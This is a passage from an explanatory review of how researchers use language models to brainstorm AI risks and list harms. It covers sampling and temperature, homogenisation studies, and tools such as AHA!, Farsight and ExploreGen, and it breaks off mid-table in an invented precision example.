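# Using language models to explore AI risks and think through the literature: methods and limits

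## Language models, risk structures and primary research: the basic ideas

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used language models to help them read and think since 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. They use the models to brainstorm, list harms and scenarios, work through formal hazard analyses, turn written arguments into causal diagrams, estimate probabilities, criticise ideas, and find, screen, summarise and cite papers. Judging the results requires some knowledge of how the models work and of the vocabulary of risk analysis.

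### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole answer comes out of this loop. In symbols, the probability of a passage of n tokens is a product:

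P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training sets the factors on the right. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) to raise the probability of that token. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

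This procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true. Predicting text well requires a great deal of factual information, but it also involves reproducing popular errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a small example. GPT-4 was asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. It chose "Presley". The right answer was Perkins, but "Presley" follows "Elvis" in so much text that the clue about the father presumably had little effect.

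### Base models and instruction-trained models

The training described so far produces a base model, which only continues text. It treats a request as the opening of a document, and may continue with anything that tends to follow such an opening. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page. To get useful work from a base model, a user has to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer, such as the heading "Ten ways an AI system could fail" and the first item of the list.

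Instruction training makes most of that craft unnecessary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. Human raters preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

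This further training took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first stage, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. So a researcher who moves from a base model to an instruction-trained one mainly gains easier access to existing abilities, more than new abilities. One drawback is that the training fits the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers who briefed them. Another is that it can make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before instruction training, but matched it less well afterwards.

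### Where the content of an answer comes from

The content of a language model's answer can come from its training text, the prompt, or documents that a search step has fetched and placed in the prompt. Researchers call this search step retrieval.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well GPT-3 could answer general-knowledge questions from its training text alone, using a collection called TriviaQA. It answered 64.3% correctly when given only an instruction and 71.2% when the prompt also contained worked examples. However, training text has an end date. GPT-4's mostly ends in September 2021, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for a model released in September 2026, gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. A model can use a paper published after its cutoff only if the paper is supplied in the prompt or through retrieval.

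The prompt is the part that the researcher controls. It can hold instructions, examples and whole documents, but the model can still add information that isn't in them. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Both models are old, so the kind of error matters more here than the exact rates.

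Retrieval lets a model draw on recent or obscure documents and cite pages that a reader can open, but the search may miss an important paper. Suppose someone asks a model whether competition between companies shortens safety testing. The general argument may come from the training text, the details from an interview transcript pasted into the prompt, and the dates from a company page found by search. Because the finished paragraph reads smoothly, the user can't tell where each claim came from without checking it.

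### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

In 2020, GPT-3 let researchers specify a task in ordinary language. Until then, good performance on a new task typically required thousands of labelled examples and a fresh round of training. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. The prompt and answer together had to fit in 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages of print, so a full research paper would not fit.

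InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's customers in January 2022. People were already using these systems for ideas. In the sample of prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by purpose, 11.2% were for brainstorming and 4.2% were for summarising. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was much more competent in professional subjects. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still invented facts and did not learn from experience.

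Much of the later progress came from further training and from the software around the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main changes. Web access and external databases supply recent facts without a new round of basic training. "Reasoning systems" generate intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This uses more computing power when the model is run but helps with harder problems. In 2025 such systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. An agent is a model combined with tools such as a browser, a memory and a computer interface, so it can plan and carry out a long task with little supervision.

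The leading models of late 2026 combine all of this. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, about 450 times GPT-3's limit and enough for dozens of papers at once, and users can choose among five levels of reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its successor, released in November 2026, set a record on a test in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a rival model that works on ambiguous problems for days, checks its own results and uses hundreds of subordinate agents. Error rates from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 years are therefore a poor guide to current performance.

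### One risk, drawn three ways

"Risk structure" here means the kinds of harm, the events that lead to them, and how those events depend on one another. For example, a company might deploy a flawed AI system while under pressure from rivals. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) lists competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety as one of the particularly important sources of catastrophic risk. Competition can have this effect because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

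A taxonomy sorts risks into named categories. Bengio and colleagues use three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Harm from the flawed system would go under malfunctions, but they discuss competitive pressure in a different chapter, among market failures. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. Such a taxonomy helps readers notice what a list has left out, but it does not record how pressure in one category produces a malfunction in another.

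A causal chain puts the events in order:

strong competitive pressure → shortened testing → deployment of a flawed system

This is more useful to someone deciding where to intervene, because it identifies testing as a step that a rule could protect. But it contains only one path and no indication of how likely each step is.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a probability for each event given the events that point to it. The same three events can serve as its nodes. One arrow runs from pressure to shortened testing and another from shortened testing to deployment. A third runs directly from pressure to deployment, since managers in a hurry may also release a system whose flaw the testers did find. Writing C for competitive pressure, S for shortened testing and D for deployment of a flawed system, the network stands for this product:

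P(C, S, D) = P(C) × P(S | C) × P(D | C, S)

Suppose the probability of strong pressure is 0.6, and the probability of shortened testing is 0.5 with strong pressure and 0.1 without it. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration.

| Strong pressure | Shortened testing | Probability of deploying a flawed system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
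| No | No | 0.05 |

With strong pressure, the probability of a flawed deployment is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. Without it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. Weighting the two cases gives 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.21 overall. The network can also be used to reason from outcome to cause. If a flawed system has been deployed, the probability that the company was under strong pressure rises from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.21, or about 0.86.

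Now suppose that a regulator makes full testing compulsory. If the arrows describe real causes, the risk falls to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Two thirds of the risk remains in the network, most of it through the direct arrow from pressure to deployment, whereas the chain implied that protecting the middle step would eliminate it. This extra precision requires seven separate numbers, each of which needs some justification, and leaving out any arrow would also be a substantive claim. Researchers have begun to use language models to convert published arguments into networks of this kind, which makes the diagrams easier to draw but doesn't make the numbers any better founded.

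### Why AI risk invites such aids

Some fields can estimate risks by counting past accidents, but the most serious harms from AI have few precedents. Weidinger and colleagues had to mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Much of the work is therefore done in words, by imagining what could happen and examining whether the reasoning holds.

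The literature is also scattered. Weidinger and colleagues drew their taxonomy from AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics, research on society and technology, reports by civil society organisations and the news. Koessler and Schuett took methods of assessing risk from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Few people read across all of these areas. Collections such as the MIT AI Risk Repository now gather many of the classifications in one place, but a language model is still attractive because it is trained on text from every field.

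Some of the basic concepts are disputed. Koessler and Schuett take "risk" to mean the possibility that an undesired event will occur, but they list two other standard definitions: the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the combination of a harm's probability with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" to mean harm from the widespread use of AI across society, while the European Union's AI Act defines it differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, has no agreed definition. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he believed the company had reached AGI and left it to users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

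Language models are better suited to some of these difficulties than others. Their broad training text helps directly with a scattered literature. The benefit is less certain with disputed concepts, because a model can lay out the rival definitions when asked and still switch between them in the middle of an argument. Where a risk has no precedent, more text cannot supply one.

### Primary research, reviewing and hypotheses

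Primary research produces new evidence or proof through experiments, observations, measurements, interviews, archival study or checked derivations. Reviewing gathers and weighs evidence that other people have produced. Generating hypotheses means proposing claims that might be true but that nobody has tested. The comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT was primary research because the researchers collected new judgements from raters. The *International AI Safety Report* is a review. A brainstormed list of ways competition might weaken safety is a set of hypotheses, however plausible each item sounds.

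Hypotheses, reviews and primary research differ in what they produce, whether a person or a model does the work. If a model writes "companies under pressure halve their testing time", it has produced a hypothesis. If it retrieves five papers on the subject and summarises them, it has produced a review, which is useful if the papers exist and the summaries are accurate. But an agent could also go through the dated records of forty releases and count the days of testing before each. That count would be new evidence, and another researcher could check it against the same records.

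## Open-ended brainstorming with GPT-3 and its successors

Brainstorming produces hypotheses, so it can be useful even when most of the ideas are bad. If a language model suggests twenty ways that competition might weaken safety testing and nineteen are wrong or obvious, the user has lost a few minutes and gained one idea to check. That made brainstorming a natural first use for GPT-3, which was unreliable about facts but easy to run again.

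### Generating many answers and keeping a few

Brainstorming with these models is usually a repeated process that starts with the user framing the question as a prompt. For a base model, the prompt might be the minutes of a workshop on safety testing that break off after the heading "Less obvious problems". For an instruction-trained model, it can be a plain request. The user then runs the same prompt several times, usually getting different outputs because the software picks tokens partly at random. The user discards most of the outputs and develops one or two by asking for detail, editing the wording or using the chosen text to start another batch.

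Sampling a model many times raises the chance of getting a useful answer. If one answer in 20 is worth keeping, and the answers are independent, the probability of getting at least one good answer from n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five attempts, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. The user still has to read all 60 and recognise any good ones. The formula doesn't hold if the answers resemble one another, because 60 rewordings of one idea amount to a single attempt.

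### What temperature changes

The main control over variety is a setting called temperature. Before the software picks a token, the model gives each candidate i a score, zᵢ. The temperature, T, determines how those scores become probabilities:

pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, the software divides each exponential by their sum. For example, at T = 1, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the top candidate has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The table gives the other probabilities and the chance that the weakest candidate turns up at least once in 20 draws.

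| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score 0 appears in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 98% |

Raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely candidate tokens to the rest, without changing their ranking or adding new ones. At temperatures near zero, the software picks the top candidate almost every time. At very high temperatures, all candidates become about equally likely, including the senseless ones, and since the setting applies to every token, a long passage soon becomes incoherent.

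Many interfaces also have a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the two leading candidates in the example add up to 0.910, so the third never appears, however often the user samples.

"More varied" here refers to tokens. Two answers can differ in almost every word and still make the same point.

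### Early users in and around AI safety

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was among the first to build a tool for this kind of work. In December 2020 it introduced a GPT-3 research assistant in its software, Elicit. Other people typed directly into OpenAI's test page, the Playground.

In 2022, one essayist interviewed GPT-3 about online apprenticeships. He ran each prompt at temperature 0 to see the most predictable answer, then raised the temperature and resubmitted it, for at least five runs in all. He kept the answers that gave him the most to think about and cut the passages that wandered. Because he had already written an essay on the subject, he knew most of what GPT-3 produced. One point new to him was that online learners' feelings of isolation might interfere with their learning, though he didn't know whether this was true.

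In another session he had GPT-3 write as Blaise Pascal, and it produced an argument that anyone who wants more innovation should look to cities rather than companies. The argument rested on a false premise about creativity in large firms, but he valued it for the questions it raised. He also noticed that GPT-3 did well on broad concepts but repeated itself or made things up when he pressed for detail.

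Instruction-trained GPT-3 took less effort to use. A user who tried it for about 12 hours in early 2022 and wrote a forum guide to it usually got a satisfactory answer in one attempt, if the model could produce one. He used it to check that he hadn't missed a major argument on a topic. When he asked for the basic arguments in a field he was studying, two of the three it gave matched his course notes, and he judged the other also correct. This is useful, but it only tests whether the model can reproduce what people commonly say. The guide also reported that an extra line break in the prompt could change the answer even at temperature 0.

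In a survey that opened in March 2022, 22 alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described how they worked and what tools they wanted. They included academics, independent researchers on grants and staff of AI organisations. About half published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for the field. They spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but individuals varied a lot. One spent half the time programming experiments, and another spent 60% thinking alone. Conversations with colleagues took up little time but ranked among the most valuable activities.

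The survey then told people to assume that various imagined tools would work. Many strongly supported the idea of simulated versions of their favourite alignment researchers that could comment on drafts. They also wanted summaries, because there was too much to read. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments by GPT-3.

The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because it had so few respondents and GPT-3 itself helped condense their written answers. Still, two respondents described problems that sampling more continuations would make worse. One had produced far too many ideas to organise, and another's biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was any good.

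### Cyborgism

Some researchers wanted people to become much faster and more skilled at selecting from a model's output. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) proposed that alignment researchers learn to steer base models by hand. They described a base model as a "simulator", which can continue any kind of text but has no goals of its own. They thought instruction training narrows what a user can get from a model and makes it more like an agent, a system that pursues goals. Because they thought work on better agents would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, they wanted the person to set the goals and use the model as a source of variety.

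They argue for base models because variation helps a researcher looking for one good idea, who cares about the best answers even if they are rare. A company with a mass-market chatbot tries to reduce variation because it cares about its worst answers.

The proposal's main example of a tool was Loom, an interface that displays continuations as a branching tree. The user can generate several continuations from any point, prune the bad ones and follow the others. Janus, the pseudonymous researcher who built Loom, described generating from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations before choosing one, then usually branching again within a paragraph. Janus wrote little text directly, often only half a sentence or a single word. Selection alone gives the user a great deal of control. Choosing one of eight continuations at each of 20 branch points, for example, selects one of 8²⁰ possible paths,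 more than a billion billion.

There is little evidence that this helps research, and Kees and Janus acknowledged that much of it was anecdotal. Janus used GPT-3 to explore new framings of alignment problems, draft forum posts and stage dialogues with simulated researchers, but said that it had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The larger benefit was a better understanding of language models. According to *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to cyborgism, participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, were working on the approach that year.

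### Could GPT-3 produce Robin Hanson's ideas?

In early 2023 a member of the effective altruism community tested whether GPT-3 could produce original ideas when given a productive pattern of argument. The pattern was one that the economist Robin Hanson often uses to argue that institutions serve hidden motives: we pretend that X is about Y, but it is more about Z, and if we cared about Y we would do A. In the prompt's example, healthcare supposedly exists to lengthen and improve lives, but much of the spending is a way to show that we care. If health were the aim, there would be more prevention and more large randomised trials.

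The test used two other patterns. One was the argument that if you've never missed a plane, you are spending too much time at airports. The other, which the tester associated with Nietzsche and Foucault, was the argument that a custom may not be the best arrangement, because it is a historical accident and other societies do without it. The tester asked ChatGPT for 20 versions of the missed-plane argument and ten of Hanson's. The tester asked text-davinci-003, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, for ten of Hanson's and ten of the historical-accident argument.

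Nobody scored all 50 answers, but several readers commented on them. One judged about half of the 20 missed-plane answers to be mostly false, and found only two both mostly true and mostly new. These were "If you've never had a cold, you're not exposing yourself to enough germs" and a similar line about parking tickets and driving in unfamiliar places. Another reader, who had expected 5% of the answers to be new and useful, picked out one from the same list, which said that people who never disagree with a relative aren't expressing their thoughts openly. One of the weakest answers was the circular advice that if you've never lost something, "you're not misplacing things often enough".

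A third reader thought the Hanson pattern had worked best, although most of its answers were illogical or made no sense. This reader's favourites were that schooling is more about preparing for standardised tests than for the future, that the beauty industry is more about unrealistic standards than self-esteem, and that the economy is more about corporate profits than providing for people. All three are familiar complaints. The tester found text-davinci-003 sharper than ChatGPT. One of its answers was that a strong military is more about projecting power than protecting citizens, and that a country that cared about protection would invest more in diplomacy. The tester and the readers found the historical-accident answers disappointingly vague. One answer was that "some societies" make decisions by intuition or consensus, with no examples given.

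The tester concluded that GPT-3 could produce somewhat original variations on a good pattern but was far from inventing one. That seems fair, although the readers knew that a machine had written the answers and had no human list for comparison. The readers also chose different favourites, so how much someone gets from the answers depends partly on what they already know. These models are now several generations old, but the tester's complaint that both tended towards safe, conventional answers still applies to newer models.

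### Better individual ideas, less variety between them

A list that helps one person may still be a problem if everyone gets the same one, because their ideas become less varied. Researchers call this homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied it by asking 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned each writer to get no help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

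Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included the chance of becoming a publishable book, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. This increase in similarity was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. Each writer had a reason to use GPT-4, even though the stories as a group became less varied.

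Something similar may be happening in science. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers that found AI tools increased individual scientists' productivity but reduced the variety of topics they studied.

### How similar are the models' answers?

Variety is hard to measure. The common method uses a program to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

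In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and had each model answer each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

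*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes these numbers and makes them look less dramatic. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study were above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose.

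Jiang and colleagues had sorted the metaphors for time into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this after reanalysing 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. They found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, with many rarer images making up the rest. For anyone who wants new ideas, one common metaphor and many rare ones are better than only two, but a user who samples five times will probably see mostly rivers.

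People might use the river metaphor just as often, since it is ancient, and neither study had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people, and GPT-4o in 99 separate sessions, for ten fitness product ideas each. They excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens. A model then sorted every idea by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need and form of product. The researchers used these categories instead of embeddings because embedding similarity can reflect style rather than substance. For example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, while two people's notes about eating more fruit scored 0.37. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the categories and GPT-4o's covered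 89. Raising GPT-4o's temperature did not close the gap.

The difference between people and GPT-4o lay mainly in their first ideas. Within a session, both moved on to new categories at almost the same rate, but the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. The first ideas of gpt-5.6-sol, a newer and more capable reasoning model, were more predictable than GPT-4o's and covered 4.2 categories. Each idea belongs to three categories, so ten identical ideas would score 3.

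### Are base models more varied?

Cyborgism assumes that instruction training removes variety that a base model still has, which Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found to be only partly right in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They tested open models at successive stages of training and found strong convergence as early as the first round of instruction training. Later stages, in which developers reward preferred or correct answers, added only a little.

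They then trained a base model on a small set of instructions and answers, including 30 metaphors that taught the format but avoided the topics and images under study. The model still developed favourite images for most of the test topics. Next they added one example of an image for each topic. If the image was already the model's favourite, the example strengthened that preference, and the image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. If the image was outlandish, such as time as a sandwich, one example had no effect, and the model adopted the image only after five to seven repetitions.

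Fortier and colleagues concluded that instruction training mostly reveals and amplifies preferences that the base model learned from its original training text. Certain prompts alone could make base models converge in the same way. A base model may still give a skilled user more variety, especially with an unusual prompt, but switching to one does not remove the underlying preferences.

### Do the usual remedies work?

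A common remedy is to give the model a persona. Deng and colleagues compared personas based on 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs with 99 ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, drawn at random from a large public collection. The entrepreneurs raised the number of combinations from 89 to 164, while the ordinary characters raised it to 208, the same as the human total. The ordinary characters' advantage was smaller with gpt-5.6-sol.

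A drawback of ordinary personas was that each session stayed closer to its character's concerns. Deng and colleagues offset this by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expand them. The table shows the number of combinations among 830 ideas from 83 people or sessions.

| Source of ideas | Ordinary procedure | List, then revise |
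|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | Not reported for this sample size | 240 |

GPT-4o exceeded the human total by 22% when personas and revision were combined, while the same revision procedure did not help people. This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, and the ranking of the conditions held in two newer models. However, it measures breadth, not whether the extra ideas were useful.

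Schaeffer and colleagues got a weaker result when they told 15 models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings spread out a great deal and the most common idea became less common, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The result was probably weaker because every session used the same poet, whereas Deng and colleagues gave each session a different character. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) similarly reports that more varied sets of personas were associated with more widely spread responses. For AI risks, this suggests running separate sessions with different personas, such as a hospital pharmacist and a port manager, instead of asking for a "creative AI expert" every time.

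Using several models is only a partial remedy. Jiang and colleagues warned that models with overlapping training may not add real diversity. Among answers from 25 models to the same request, they found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model's answers were completely separate from the others', and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the answers were completely mixed. A second model is therefore likely to add something, but two models suggesting the same risk is poor evidence that the risk is important.

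The remaining advice is to write one's own list before looking at the model's. None of these experiments tested this directly, but some evidence supports it indirectly. In the story experiment, writers with access to GPT-4's ideas produced stories about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided writers did, which Doshi and Hauser interpreted as anchoring. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), a review, describes similar effects elsewhere and reports that an AI partner improved individual creativity on simple tasks but reduced it on complex ones, where people became fixed on its suggestions. Thinking about AI risk is presumably more like the complex tasks.

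When people write down their own ideas before they have all read the same suggestions, those ideas draw on each person's different experience. People can still get stuck on their early ideas, and in the fitness experiment they did so about as much as GPT-4o.

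## Generating lists of harms and risk scenarios

Personas widen a brainstorm by changing who the model writes as. Some tools for assessing AI products also divide up the question, so that the model considers one affected group and one kind of failure at a time and answers in a fixed format. This produces a list of harms that people can sort, count and compare. Developers already have checklists and templates for this work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that researchers now also use language models to supply realistic examples and broaden the range of consequences that developers consider.

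### From a product description to a list

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for listing possible harms, built around GPT-3. The user describes an AI application in a few sentences, for example software that recommends which job applicants to hire. GPT-3 then proposes stakeholders, the people and organisations that the software could affect. Some are obvious, such as the applicant and the hiring manager, and others are indirect, such as the applicant's family. The stakeholders form the rows of a table, and the columns are kinds of failure, such as rejecting a qualified applicant (a false negative) or recommending an unqualified one (a false positive).

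For each combination of stakeholder and failure, AHA! writes an unfinished story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place, describes the failure and stops at "you may be harmed because". The model completes the sentence, usually several times. Ten stakeholders, four failures and three completions for each combination would give 120 sentences, many of them near-repeats. Someone then has to merge the duplicates, sort the rest into categories and rate them.

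Merging similar harms takes judgement. Damage to one doctor's reputation and damage to the reputation of the whole medical profession are the same type of harm, but Buçinca and colleagues counted them separately because the consequences are so different.

Later tools can impose a tighter format. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 inside an online whiteboard. The prompt specifies one risk at a time, in under ten words, written as a verb, an object and a category. It gives "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good answer and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. The categories closely match the six areas in the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. This makes the risks easy to sort, but a harm that fits none of the six still has to go into one.

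### People and GPT-3 on the same task

Buçinca and colleagues tested AHA! on five applications. They gave the same unfinished stories to GPT-3 and to 98 paid online workers, collected three answers per story from each source, and sorted all 4,113 answers by hand. Only 7% were nonsense or not harms, and the workers wrote 63% of those. The table shows the average number of different kinds of harm each source produced per stakeholder.

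| Application | Workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Assessing loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The combined lists were clearly longer, but they drew on six answers per story instead of three. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would also have covered more harms than three, and the experiment didn't compare the combined lists with six GPT-3 answers. The kinds of harm described are better evidence that people and GPT-3 complement each other. Overall, GPT-3 wrote more about lost opportunities, poor service and damage to well-being, while the workers wrote more about legal trouble, reputations and demeaning portrayals of social groups.

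The experiment also tested whether varying the failure changes the answers. False positives and false negatives led to clearly different harms in the two applications that screen text, but the difference was weaker or absent in the other three. Changing a single error to a repeated one had no detectable effect in any application, perhaps because the wording hardly changed (in one story, for example, "a post" became "posts"). Naming a harm in the story, such as financial strain, had a clear effect in all five applications, but users can only name harms they have already thought of.

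### Do the lists help people think?

Nine people who work on responsible AI brainstormed harms for one of these applications and then read AHA!'s list. All nine found sensible harms they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten about human content moderators, whose work is very stressful. Several worried, though, that AHA! replaced thinking up harms with reading through hundreds of them. Another participant imagined warning an executive that a product had 700 legal issues. That count would be misleading, because it depends on how many cells the table has and how often the user samples each one. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after a team has made its own list.

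Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, measured whether using their tool changes what people can later do without it. Farsight works inside the software developers use to write prompts. It finds news reports about related AI failures and has a language model build a tree of possible uses, the stakeholders in each use, and the harms to each stakeholder. Users can edit any branch or add new ones.

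The study recruited 42 participants at Google. They first spent ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. They then listed harms for a system that detects toxic text, using one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a document combining a Microsoft guide with a published taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms for an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The number barely changed for those who had used the document.

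Before using an aid, most participants started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from a person using the product in a particular situation. Farsight also led more people to consider harms that follow from other harms. One participant read that biased software might unfairly reject job applicants and added that this could undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

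It is much less clear whether the harms were any better. Seven raters, four of whom wrote the paper, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and three of the seven rated each harm. Neither score changed significantly, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that quality held steady as quantity rose. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

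### Starting from uses

Many Farsight participants said the hardest part was imagining how people would use a product. In *ExploreGen* (2024), Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues gave this step to GPT-4, with facial recognition and analysis as their test case. They asked it for uses in 46 areas of life, most of them taken from the European Union's AI Act. For each use, it had to give the area, purpose, technical capability, operator and people affected. One example in the prompt was a school that tracks attendance by matching students' faces against a database.

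GPT-4 produced 138 uses and labelled eight of them unrealistic. One was detecting plant diseases, which has nothing to do with faces. Such answers were more common in areas like farming, where the technology has few applications. More generally, a model given a table or template will usually fill every cell, including those that should stay empty.

GPT-4 then sorted the uses by their legal status under the AI Act, classing 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Three compliance experts reviewed each label, and for 94.5% of the uses at least two of them agreed with GPT-4. However, the experts saw GPT-4's label and reasons before answering, and Herdel and colleagues suggest that some may simply have accepted the label. Agreement among the experts was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale like the one above. In one case, GPT-4 classed the use of video footage to identify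 criminal suspects as high-risk, but two experts thought the law prohibited it and the third thought the risk was limited or low.

### Precision and coverage

To judge a whole list, researchers can compare it with a reference list, such as a published taxonomy. Two measures are useful:

precision = generated harms that match the reference list / all generated harms

coverage = reference harms with at least one match / all reference harms

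In an invented example, the reference list for a hiring tool contains five harms, and a model produces eight statements after duplicates are merged.

| Reference harm | Matching statements |
|---|---|
| Qualified applicants lose jobs | 2 |
| Some social groups face more rejections | 3 |
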